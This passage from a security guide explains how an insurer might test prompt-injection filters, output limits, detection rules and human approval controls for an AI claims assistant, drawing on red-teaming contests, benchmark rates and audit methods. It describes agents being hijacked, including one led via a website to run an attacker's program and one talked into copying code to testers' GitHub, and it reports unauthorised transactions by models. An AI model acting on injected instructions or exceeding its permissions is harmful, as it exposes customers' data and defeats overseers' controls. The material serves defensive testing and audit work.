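Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants, unlike a stranger writing to the insurer, could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the contest gave each attack only one turn, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who builds up to his request over several messages. The researchers also asked for filters to be turned off where developers normally use them. The contest therefore measured how well models resist injection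 by themselves, like the first row of the insurer's table, and can't show how much a filter such as C1 would add.

The organisers reran a selection of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded against Opus 4.5. If the insurer collected its attacks by trying them on a cheap, weak model, a stronger model could get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to better attacks.

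CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests especially for testing models that already resist known attacks.

### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has since turned the contest into a benchmark, with new rounds of attacks. Developers usually report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic and OpenAI published results in their system cards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports figures that Gray Swan itself published late in 2026.

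| Model | Attack set | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% | iAfrica |

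The best current models are much harder to hijack than the worst, so the choice of model matters. But GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, and one likely reason is that OpenAI's larger set includes attacks from a later round. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra also come from different sets, so comparing them directly would unfairly make Astra look worse.

A model's rate in one setting is also a poor guide to its rate in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a programming environment, but when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The claims assistant neither programs nor operates a graphical interface, so the insurer can use published rates to choose a model but needs its own trial to evaluate C1.

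### Repeated attempts

In the insurer's trial, an attack got past C1 in 2% of attempts. That sounds low, but a thief can send as many emails as he likes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a success rate of 2% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Without C1 the rate was 6%, and the probability would be 99.8%. C1 stops two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, but a patient thief is likely to get through either way. The filter does slow him down, since he needs 35 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 12 without it.

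Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a good example from another Gray Swan test:

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for a hundred, likely because the 4.7% is an average of easy and hard cases. Attacks succeed within a few attempts in the easy cases but may take hundreds in the hard ones. The results for Opus 5 in the programming test show the same pattern. If each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in only 13.

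Repetition still helps the attacker. When CAISI tried its five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. How much repetition would help against C1 depends on the filter's design. If C1 always makes the same decision on the same text, resending a blocked email 100 times achieves nothing, and the thief has to reword it.

Dependence between attempts can also help the thief, who learns from his failures and can reuse whatever works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks didn't always work again, but they worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. For a model like Opus 4.5, which resisted 99.5% of first attempts, a second theft would therefore be far easier than the first.

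The average number of successful attacks, unlike the chance of at least one, doesn't depend on whether the attacks are independent of each other. If 10 of the 10,000 emails a day were attacks, and each had a 2% chance of success, the insurer would have about 73 thefts a year on average.

### When no attempt succeeds

Suppose the insurer improves C1, and 300 new attempts all fail. The true success rate may still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, the insurer looks for the rate at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

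(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1.0%

If no attack succeeds in a trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 300 failed attempts, for example, the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a thief who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

This bound also assumes independent attempts. If testers write each of ten ideas in 30 slightly different ways, they learn less than they would from 300 independent attempts. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent attempts as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of versions of each idea and *ρ* is how strongly the results for versions of the same idea are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

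| *ρ* | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

When every attempt fails, the testers can't estimate *ρ* from the results. They have to judge it from how similar the attacks are, or from a run without C1 in which some attacks succeed.

Near-copies of attacks are common. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but one participant still contributed 63 successful attacks with almost the same text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. A report should give the number of distinct attack ideas alongside the number of attempts.

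No attack succeeded in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, which made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The test used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second model that blocks dangerous tool calls. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. If the ten attempts at a scenario always succeeded or failed together, it would be 2.3%. Both bounds are very good, but they apply only to attacks like those in the test.

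The importance of that restriction became clear in August 2026. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. By the calculation above, the upper bound on the success rate is between 0.4% and 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a different kind of attack, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. He set up a website so that the reasonable steps the agent took to read it ended with the agent running his program, although he never told it to do anything harmful.

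There was nothing wrong with the firm's arithmetic. Its scenarios just didn't include this idea, and running them another thousand times wouldn't have helped.

### The objection that no filter could pass

A company that sells filters might reasonably object that an adaptive test can have only one result, because somebody will eventually get past any filter given enough skilled people, time and feedback. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that even OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. On this view, the insurer would be failing C1 for not doing something impossible.

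I think the complaint is right about pass-or-fail tests. Anthropic calls its attacker model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The insurer would learn more by reporting how often C1 fails within 1, 10 and 100 attempts when testers have the access a real fraudster would have. OpenAI reports jailbreak resistance as a function of the number of attempts. A filter that forces a thief to send 35 emails instead of 12 may be well worth having if somebody notices the attack by the twentieth email.

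But the complaint doesn't help the customer whose record was lost. If no filter can be good enough, the insurer shouldn't rely on one to protect the records and should instead judge the whole system by how much harm an attacker can do when the filter fails.

A simple limit in the database can reduce losses far more than a big improvement in the filter. If one successful email could make the assistant export all 100,000 customer records, making C1 ten times better, so that 0.2% of attacks got through instead of 2%, would cut the chance of a theft in 100 independent attempts from 87% to 18%. A successful thief would still get every record. If the insurer instead left C1 alone and had the database release only one record for each incoming email, 100 attempts would yield two records on average.

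The repaired C2 protects better than C1 against this kind of theft, because rewording or repeating the attack does not change what the mail program checks. The zero in the C2 row of the insurer's table is therefore better evidence than a zero for C1 would be, provided that someone has also read the code and confirmed that all mail goes through the check.

Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences that restrict what an agent can do and keep outside text from steering it. NIST mentions in a request for information in the Federal Register (2026) that organisations have begun to apply two older principles, least privilege and zero trust, to agents. Zero trust means verifying each request even if it comes from inside the network.

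It matters that the limit is in code, because a written policy alone doesn't stop every unauthorised action. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy, which was only in the models' instructions, cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra.

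### What the limits cost

In the insurer's trial, C2 passed an extra 10 ordinary emails in every 1,000 to staff, or 100 a day. These might come from customers who have moved house, or from lawyers and brokers writing on a customer's behalf. At three minutes each, they would take five hours of staff time a day, and an email that arrives on Friday night might wait until Monday. An employee who approves 100 harmless exceptions a day may also stop reading them carefully, which would weaken the rule against the kind of email a thief is likely to send.

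Other drawbacks are harder to see in a trial. Suppose two of the insurer's customers crash into each other. Each is entitled to some details about the other, such as a name and a policy number, but the repaired C2 blocks any email that contains another customer's details. The limit of one record per email is also a problem, because the assistant may need both files to answer. The insurer could add an exception for collisions that releases only those two details, but it would then have to stop people from inventing a collision to use the exception, perhaps by requiring an employee to link the two claims first. Leaving all such claims to staff would be safer and simpler, but the assistant would no longer do some of the work the insurer bought it for.

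## Building and testing detection rules

C1 lets some attacks through, and C2 controls only email, so it would not stop a thief who got a record out another way. The insurer therefore also needs to detect attacks while they are happening. C3, the alert on unusual record look-ups, is meant to do this.

So far C3 is little more than a phrase on the control map, because nobody has defined "unusual". Security staff call the work of turning such a phrase into a reliable alert detection engineering. It goes roughly in this order:

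1. Pick a behaviour from the threat model.
2. Work out which events would reveal it.
3. Confirm that the system logs those events.
4. Write the rule.
5. Trigger the rule with a safe reproduction of the behaviour.
6. Vary how the behaviour happens and see whether the rule still fires.
7. Tune the rule to reduce false alarms.
8. Repeat the tests after each change.

For the first step, the insurer can use the misdirected reply from its threat model, in which a policyholder's email makes the assistant send him someone else's details. The behaviour to detect is the assistant reading one customer's record while handling another person's email, because the assistant has to read the victim's details somewhere, however the policyholder words his email.

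### The events an AI agent leaves behind

For an AI agent, the insurer needs at least five kinds of telemetry, or recorded events:

| Telemetry | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The text and number of each email | Who started the work, and any hidden instructions |
| Retrieved content | The repair estimate that the assistant read | Instructions that arrived through the document store |
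| Tool calls with their arguments | A look-up of customer 48213 | Which record the assistant read |
| Identity used | The account behind each call | Whether the assistant or an employee made the request |
| Network traffic | Connections from the assistant's server | Data leaving by a route other than the mail program |

Detection rules depend on the arguments of an AI agent's tool calls as much as on the calls themselves. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, of an assistant that managed a company's source code. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was part of an authorised security exercise, and it copied sensitive internal code to the testers' account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so a log that recorded only the site's name would have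 looked normal. The log also needed to record which account received the code.

The reliability of a log also depends on which system keeps it. An agent can usually describe what it has done, but the model writes that description and may make mistakes or follow hidden instructions to leave something out. The customer database logs every record it releases, regardless of what the model writes. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE research group, applies similar reasoning to ordinary computers. Different parts of an operating system generate different events, and an attacker can sometimes avoid triggering the higher-level events by sending requests directly to a lower level.

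The database log still lacks the email numbers, which is the gap the insurer found with STRIDE. The program that passes on the model's tool calls should add them, because an attacker might be able to change a number the model supplied.

Detailed logs also create a privacy problem, because they can contain the same customer details the insurer is trying to protect. Participants in a NIST workshop identified this conflict between preserving evidence and protecting sensitive information, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The insurer could log record numbers instead of the records' contents, and restrict who can open the stored emails. NIST plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change for AI, but its road map sets no deadlines, so for now the insurer has to decide for itself which fields to log.

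### Checking that the events reach the log

A missing field can make a rule useless without anyone noticing. SANS, a security training organisation, gives the example of an analyst who searched web proxy logs (records of website visits) for file hashes, which are short codes used to identify files. The logs arrived and the search ran, but it could not find anything because those logs don't contain hashes.

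Broken detection rules seem to be common. The vendor CardinalOps found that, on average, 13% of an organisation's detection rules can never fire, for reasons such as misconfigured data sources and missing fields (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*). Another vendor's study of 14,652 detections found that 47% needed fixing (Markovic, 2026, *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*). These percentages may be high, because security vendors have an interest in finding such faults.

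The check for C3 takes a few minutes. An employee has the assistant look up a fictitious customer, then finds the entry and confirms that it includes the record number, email number, account and time. She should look for the entry in the system where the rule will run, because fields can be lost between the database and that system.

### Behaviour that is usually innocent

Reading customer records is the assistant's normal work, so a look-up by itself is weak evidence of an attack. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls an ATT&CK technique ambiguous when its observable characteristics don't reveal whether the intent is malicious. For example, both attackers and administrators check how a computer's network is configured.

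Defenders therefore need context. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Context to Determine Intent* distinguishes three kinds. For C3, peripheral context might be a warning from another insurer about a new fraud. Chain-level context would be what happened before and after the look-up, such as a reply to a stranger. Technique-level context would be details of the look-up itself, such as whose record it was.

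In February 2026 MITRE added a method for choosing logs. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) describes how to find the minimum telemetry, the smallest set of logs that still supports good detection. A log belongs in this set if it contains what a defender needs to distinguish malicious activity from benign, and if that information is accurate, timely and robust enough to justify collecting it.

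They then rank the candidate logs with a confidence score based on six metrics:

- fidelity: how rich and precise the data is;
- noise: how much data the log generates;
- timeliness: how soon after the activity the data arrives;
- robustness: how hard it is for an attacker to evade detection;
- coverage: how many ways of carrying out the technique the log can reveal;
- context: how much the log helps to establish intent.

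The score excludes cost because it differs between organisations. For C3, the assistant's own account of its work would score poorly on robustness. A nightly copy of the database log would be accurate but up to a day late. The live database log, with email numbers attached, is probably the best choice.

The partner companies tested the scoring, but *Context to Confidence* gives no figures on whether teams that follow it catch more attacks. Cunningham and Feffer ask users to track their false positives, missed detections and workload over time, and that data would help show whether they do.

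### Writing the rule and triggering it

The first version of the rule could raise an alert when the assistant, while handling an email, reads a record that belongs to neither the sender nor a client for whom the sender is a registered broker or lawyer. The insurer would run this rule in its SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many programs and checks them against rules. Many organisations write such rules in Sigma, an open format that software can convert for different SIEM products.

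To trigger the rule safely, a tester sets up two fictitious customers and sends a request for one customer's record that carries the number of an email from the other. This first test leaves out the model because, if the tester started with a malicious email and no alert appeared, she couldn't tell whether the rule had failed or the model had ignored the email's instructions. She should also make an ordinary look-up, which should not cause an alert.

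After that she can test the whole path in a separate copy of the system, starting with an injected email. MITRE's planned emulation playbooks for chatbots might help with this. She should also read the alert as the night shift would see it, since an alert without the email's number gives the employee little to investigate.

### One technique, many procedures

If the alert fires, the insurer knows only that its rule catches one procedure. SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) explains that if two tools do the same thing and a rule detects only one, the rule depends on details of that tool and not on the behaviour.

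Suppose the insurer lists eight ways the assistant could read another customer's details. It could look up the record by customer number, policy number, name or telephone number. It could also run a search that returns several customers at once, or find the details in an old letter, a past ticket or a claim file that names the other driver. The tester tries all eight, and C3 fires only for the first four. It misses the search because the log contains the search term but not the records returned, and it misses the last three because they never involve the customer database.

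A control map would still list C3 against the technique. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, a September 2026 post, Antonia Feffer proposes reporting the fraction instead. She calls each behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation, so the insurer has 4/8 implementation coverage. Her example is a scheduled task on Windows, which an attacker can create from the command line, with a script or by editing the system's settings directly. Two organisations can both mark this technique green even if one detects far more of these methods than the other.

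The denominator is only as accurate as the list of methods it counts. MITRE compiles its list from the procedures in ATT&CK and a public collection of attack tests, so any method that nobody has published will be missing. A language model does much of the sorting. The insurer's list of eight could also be missing a method.

Small changes can defeat a rule even within one implementation. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 public Sigma rules from 2021 that cover programs starting on Windows. They fully or partly evaded 129 (44%) by writing the same command slightly differently. Another 12 were broken and didn't detect what they were meant to. The maintainers have since revised the collection, but Uetz and colleagues consider evasion inherent in rules of this kind because no one can list every variation.

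### Scoring how hard a rule is to evade

MITRE's method for rating this is Summiting the Pyramid, named after the security specialist David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks the clues defenders use by how hard they are for an attacker to change. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2024) dates the first release to 2023 and notes that the public Sigma collection now has a label for these scores.

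The method gives each part of a rule a level from 1 to 5. The level names below come from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025). The examples apply the levels loosely to the claims assistant, because MITRE designed them for ordinary computers and networks.

| Level | Name | Example of what C3 could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ephemeral values | A particular sender's address |
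| 2 | Core to adversary-brought tool or outside boundary | Formatting typical of one criminal's email software |
| 3 | Core to pre-existing tools or inside boundary | Use of the insurer's own search tool |
| 4 | Core to some implementations of (sub-)technique | A database look-up of someone else's record |
| 5 | Core to sub-technique or technique | Any reading of someone else's details, from any source |

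A thief can get a new address in a minute, but he can't steal the details without the activity at level 5. C3 as written is at level 4. To raise it to level 5, the insurer would have to log which customer each letter, ticket and claim file belongs to.

A second score covers where the event comes from. On a computer, the source can be an application, the less privileged part of the operating system ("user mode") or its core (the kernel). For network traffic, the score depends on whether the defender can see the contents of messages or only their headers.

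A rule that is hard to evade may still be bad if the behaviour it detects is common in normal work. The 2026 version therefore also scores precision, meaning how well a signal distinguishes malicious activity from benign. MITRE has released a calculator that estimates the robustness, precision and implementation coverage of a set of Sigma rules. It relies on detailed field mappings for two kinds of Windows log, so it wouldn't be much use for an AI agent's tool calls. The insurer can use the method, but it has to make its own list of implementations and judge the scores by hand.

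### What technique labels meant in commercial products

The most thorough study of these labels is *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* by Virkud, Inam and colleagues (USENIX Security 2024). They compared the labels on the detection rules of three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic), as of October 2022, with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
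|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Counting only rules rated high-risk or above | no risk score | 25% | 26% |

The last row matters because analysts tend to handle high-risk alerts first. For Splunk and Elastic, about half the coverage came only from rules that a busy team might postpone or ignore.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to work out why. For 21, the suggested detection methods were ineffective, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Thirteen involved systems other than the computers these products monitor, and nine depended on each customer's own applications. A vendor could raise its coverage by writing rules for those first 21, but its customers would mostly get more false alarms.

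Vendors also often gave the same threat different technique labels, each of them defensible. The researchers saw this among 37 specific threats, such as a named piece of malware, for which at least two products had rules. An organisation that changed products could therefore see its coverage change without detecting anything new.

Virkud and colleagues show that technique coverage is a poor measure of detection. They read the rules but didn't run attacks against the products, so their study doesn't show which product detects more.

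The 2022 figures are out of date. In October 2025, MITRE replaced ATT&CK's short detection notes with more structured "detection strategies" and "analytics", which may have helped people write better rules. But *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, summarises a newer MITRE case study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows that reached a similar conclusion, that technique labels alone don't show the depth or quality of detection.

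### Published rules for AI agents

Rules for AI agents are newer and have the same problem with labels. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is an open collection of more than 400 rules. They mostly search for patterns in text, such as a model's input or the arguments of a tool call. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, they cover all ten entries in OWASP's list for agents and 78 of the 85 techniques in the SAFE-MCP catalogue.

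The project also published the share of attacks that its rules caught in various test collections:

| Test collection | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks collected from the internet | 98.0% |
| hackaprompt | 66.0% |
| garak, all types of attack | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench and PromptInject | 0.0% |

Every rule had passed its own tests. The rules work well on attacks with a recognisable structure but miss reworded ones. Some of the low scores are a little unfair, because AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests, which rules written to protect agents may have little reason to catch. The project deserves credit for publishing its zero scores, and it recommends using the rules alongside other controls, such as human review of high-risk actions.

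Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, tested detection rules written by a program. The program took attacks that had succeeded against a deliberately vulnerable AI application and filled in a rule template for each. The first templates searched only for keywords and caught none of 50 new harmful prompts. Better templates caught 30 in Maiorano's own software but only 15 in a real SIEM system, a drop that Maiorano attributes to a compatibility workaround. On a second set, the rules caught 7 of 50. They also flagged 7.7% of harmless prompts. At that rate, the insurer's 10,000 emails a day would produce 770 false alerts. Maiorano presents the rules as drafts for an analyst to improve.

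*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests ways to find AI agents that employees run without permission, using 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads. Rules based on typical agent behaviour missed an agent whose model ran on the same computer and another that worked through a browser. A detector that identified the AI service each agent connected to caught all 12 in most runs, with no false alarms, but it can't find an agent whose service it doesn't recognise.

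The evidence is thin. It consists of a project's measurements of its own rules, a preprint by one author, and a test with 21 programs. None of the detection rates comes from an agent in daily business use. The insurer could borrow patterns from ATR to catch crude attacks, but it shouldn't assume any published rate will apply to its customers' emails.

### False alarms

Suppose the insurer's rule wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tool calls, which sounds excellent. The assistant makes 40,000 calls a day, so there are about 40 false alerts. They might come from relatives writing on a customer's behalf, from the other driver in a collision, or from people who mistyped a policy number. If two calls a day are malicious and the rule catches 90% of them, there are 1.8 real alerts on average:

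1.8 / (1.8 + 40) ≈ 4%

So about 24 of every 25 alerts are false. At ten minutes each, the alerts take seven hours of staff time a day, and staff may grow careless with them, as with the exceptions to C2.

The insurer can add a second condition, that nothing on file (such as a shared claim or address) connects the sender with the record's owner. Suppose this removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. It could also apply the original rule to fewer calls, such as the 4,000 a day that come from emails by people who bought their policy in the last three months. Here are the results:

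| Version of the rule | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all calls | 40 | 1.8 | 4% |
| With the second condition | 2 | 1.62 | 45% |
| New policyholders only, if both malicious calls are among them | 4 | 1.8 | 31% |
| New policyholders only, if one of the two is among them | 4 | 0.9 | 18% |

Both changes help a lot, but they give attackers new ways to avoid the alert. A thief could stage a small collision with the victim to create a shared claim, or wait three months before starting. Restricting the rule helps only if it removes false alerts. The insurer would gain nothing by limiting C3 to calls that look up records, because C3 never fires on other calls. There would still be 40 false alerts, and only the percentage would change.

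Two malicious calls a day is also a lot. The data that Uetz and colleagues used to test their own detection system had about 145,000 harmless events for every malicious one. At that ratio, the original rule would produce about 160 false alerts for every real one, so only 0.6% of its alerts would be real. When attacks are rare, almost every alert will be false, however good the rule is. The insurer should then focus on keeping alerts few enough for people to investigate each one properly. Two alerts a day is manageable, even if months pass without a real attack.

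The insurer can measure the false-alarm rate by running the rule on real traffic for a few weeks and having staff check what it flags. The 90% figure has to come from tests like the eight look-ups, and it applies only to attacks like those.

### From the alert to a decision

An alert can be correct and still come too late. The insurer should time the whole sequence in a drill, which might go like this:

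| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The assistant reads the wrong customer's record |
| 14:00:06 | It puts the details in an outgoing message |
| 14:05 | The log reaches the SIEM system and the alert fires |
| 14:47 | An employee reads the alert and blocks the sender |

The time to alert is 5 minutes and the time to a person's decision is 47 minutes. The assistant makes about 1,300 more tool calls in that time. The alert is correct, but it doesn't stop the message by itself. A report that says only "C3 detected the attack" would leave out this delay.

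Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. At a steady rate, the loop would have cost at least $12,500 even if someone had stopped it after 15 minutes. Participants in NIST's workshop similarly warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

For fast attacks, the system has to act before a person can. The mail program could hold any message that follows a suspicious look-up until an employee releases it. Each false alarm then delays a real customer, so the rule needs to be stricter than one that only alerts staff. However, a stricter rule can miss more attacks. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested simple rules for noticing when an AI agent was failing at its task, for example by repeating the same steps. On one set of programming tasks,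 the strictest setting caused no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures. These were ordinary failures, not attacks, but the insurer faces a similar choice. It could hold messages automatically in the few clearest cases and send the rest to staff for review.

The drill should take place several times, including at night and without warning to the people who read the alerts. The insurer should report the slowest response times as well as the typical one, and count any test alerts that staff dismissed as false alarms.

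### Repeating the tests after a change

A working detection rule may fail because someone has renamed a field in the database log. Changes to the rule can also break it, since each exception added to reduce false alarms may also exclude an attack. Maiorano's rules lost half their detections when they were moved to different software, although they were still meant to find the same things.

The insurer should therefore save its eight look-ups and a few hundred ordinary emails as an automatic test, and run it whenever it changes the model, a tool, the log format or the rule. Some changes also require a new look-up. Giving the assistant access to phone call transcripts, for example, creates a ninth way to read someone else's details. The results of the eight existing look-ups would stay the same, because none of them uses the transcripts.

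## Testing whether a control operates as designed over time

The insurer can rerun its tests of C3 in minutes because the control runs entirely in software. C2, the rule about where the assistant's email may go, also depends on employees, who approve exceptions to it. A test message can't show whether they checked each exception properly in August. Someone has to go through the records from that period to find out, as auditors have long done with financial controls.

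### Design and operating effectiveness

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 2201* covers audits of a company's controls over its financial reporting. The standard isn't about AI, but its two central definitions suit the claims assistant well:

- A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed.
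- A control operates effectively if it runs as designed and the people who perform it do have that authority and competence.

*AU-C §940* (2019), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), defines a control objective as the aim or purpose of a control.

The original C2 had a design fault, the loophole for thieves who were also customers. If employees now approve exceptions without reading them, the repaired C2 has an operating fault. Rewriting the rule won't fix that, just as training wouldn't have closed the loophole.

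The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

| Method | What the auditor would do for C2 |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask employees how they approve exceptions |
| Observation | Watch them do it |
| Inspection | Read the approval records |
| Re-performance | Take the original request, decide it again and compare the two decisions |

Inquiry alone is never enough. Observation has an obvious weakness too, since most people are careful while an auditor is watching.

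The PCAOB also doesn't let auditors infer that a control works because they have found no errors in the accounts. The same goes for C2. If no customer has complained about a misdirected file, the rule may be working, no thief may have tried yet, or the victims may not have found out.

Security assessors have their own version of these methods. NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), the companion to the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, uses three methods: examine, interview and test. Examining means reading documents, inspecting settings or watching an activity. NIST's *Test* defines testing as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with what the assessor expected. Assessors will presumably use the same methods for the AI overlays that NIST is developing under the name COSIS.

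NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which accompanies worked examples for an older edition, distinguishes three levels of depth for each method. At the basic level, an assessor reviews a document for the required content and obvious errors. At the most thorough level, she analyses whether it is correct, complete and consistent. Coverage also has three levels, from a basic sample to a "sufficiently large" one. Two assessors could both report that they examined the approval log, although one read ten lines and the other reconstructed a month of decisions. A customer should therefore ask for the depth and the sample size along with the result.

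### A test of C2 over one quarter

Since its attack trial, the insurer has added registered brokers and lawyers to their clients' records. Staff now approve about 20 exceptions a day, or about 1,800 in a 90-day quarter, down from 100 a day.

The auditor starts by writing down what C2 was supposed to do, and when:

*From July to September, the mail program sent a customer's details only to an address on that customer's record, unless an authorised employee first confirmed that the recipient was entitled to them and recorded the reason.*

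A control that combines a software rule with a person's decision needs a different test for each part. Software that hasn't changed should treat the same message the same way every time. The PCAOB therefore lets auditors test a fully automated control once and rely on that result in later years, as long as they verify that nobody has changed the control and the company has effective controls over who can alter its programs. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking.

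Benchmarking can miss a problem when an unchanged program depends on data that has changed. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates. C2 also depends on data, in its case the addresses in the customer database. If a thief has had an address changed, the mail program will work as designed but send the file to the thief, so the auditor should also check a sample of address changes.

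To test the employees' decisions, the auditor needs a list of every exception. She has to build it from records that the approvers don't keep, because the approval log, with its 1,800 entries, omits any message that went out without approval. The mail server logs everything it sends, and the database log now has an email number for each look-up. She can combine the two to find every message sent to an address that wasn't in the record the assistant had read. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a security company's co-founder, similarly recommends relying on the log of whichever system receives an agent's requests.

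Suppose this produces 1,812 messages, 12 more than the approval log contains. All 12 went out on one evening in August, when the mail program failed and an engineer sent the queue through a backup server that didn't apply C2. No sample from the approval log, however large, would have included them. Even the longer list may be incomplete, because the assistant can also find a customer's details in old letters and tickets, which the database log doesn't cover.

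The auditor then picks 60 of the 1,800 approvals at random. She should draw them herself and not announce them in advance, since staff could otherwise tidy up the records. For each one she opens the original email and the evidence that the recipient was entitled to the details, such as a signed authority. She makes her own decision before she looks at the reason the employee gave. She also checks that the approver was authorised to decide and approved the message before it went out.

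She finds two exceptions, the auditor's term for cases where the control didn't operate as described. In one, a lawyer was entitled to the file but the employee left the reason blank. In the other, an employee using a colleague's log-in gave a customer's file to the customer's brother without her permission.

The PCAOB doesn't expect a control to operate without deviation, so the auditor has to judge what caused each one. The blank reason is harmless in itself, and the insurer can prevent more by making the field compulsory. The brother's case is much more serious. The person who approved it may have treated other relatives the same way, and the shared log-in makes it hard to tell which approvals were hers. The auditor should look at every approval made under that log-in and find out how many other people share log-ins.

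The 12 unapproved messages may matter more than either exception. They suggest that C2 stops working whenever the mail program fails, and the PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than that it is. The insurer could fix this by having the backup server hold the assistant's mail until the main program is running again.

### What a sample of 60 can show

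If the auditor had found no exceptions, she could have calculated an upper bound on the true exception rate with the same formula that gave the bound for failed attacks in the trial of C1. Finding exceptions raises the bound:

| Approvals checked | Exceptions found | Confidence | Upper bound on the exception rate | Faulty approvals this allows, of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 90% | 9% | About 160 |
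| 60 | 0 | 95% | 5% | About 90 |
| 60 | 1 | 95% | 8% | About 140 |
| 60 | 2 | 95% | 10% | About 180 |

A sample of 25 approvals is quite weak evidence. If the control fails one time in ten, the chance of finding no failures in the sample is 0.9^25, or about 7%. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1%, the auditor would have to check about 275 approvals and find no failures. At ten minutes each, that would take 46 hours, compared with ten hours for a sample of 60.

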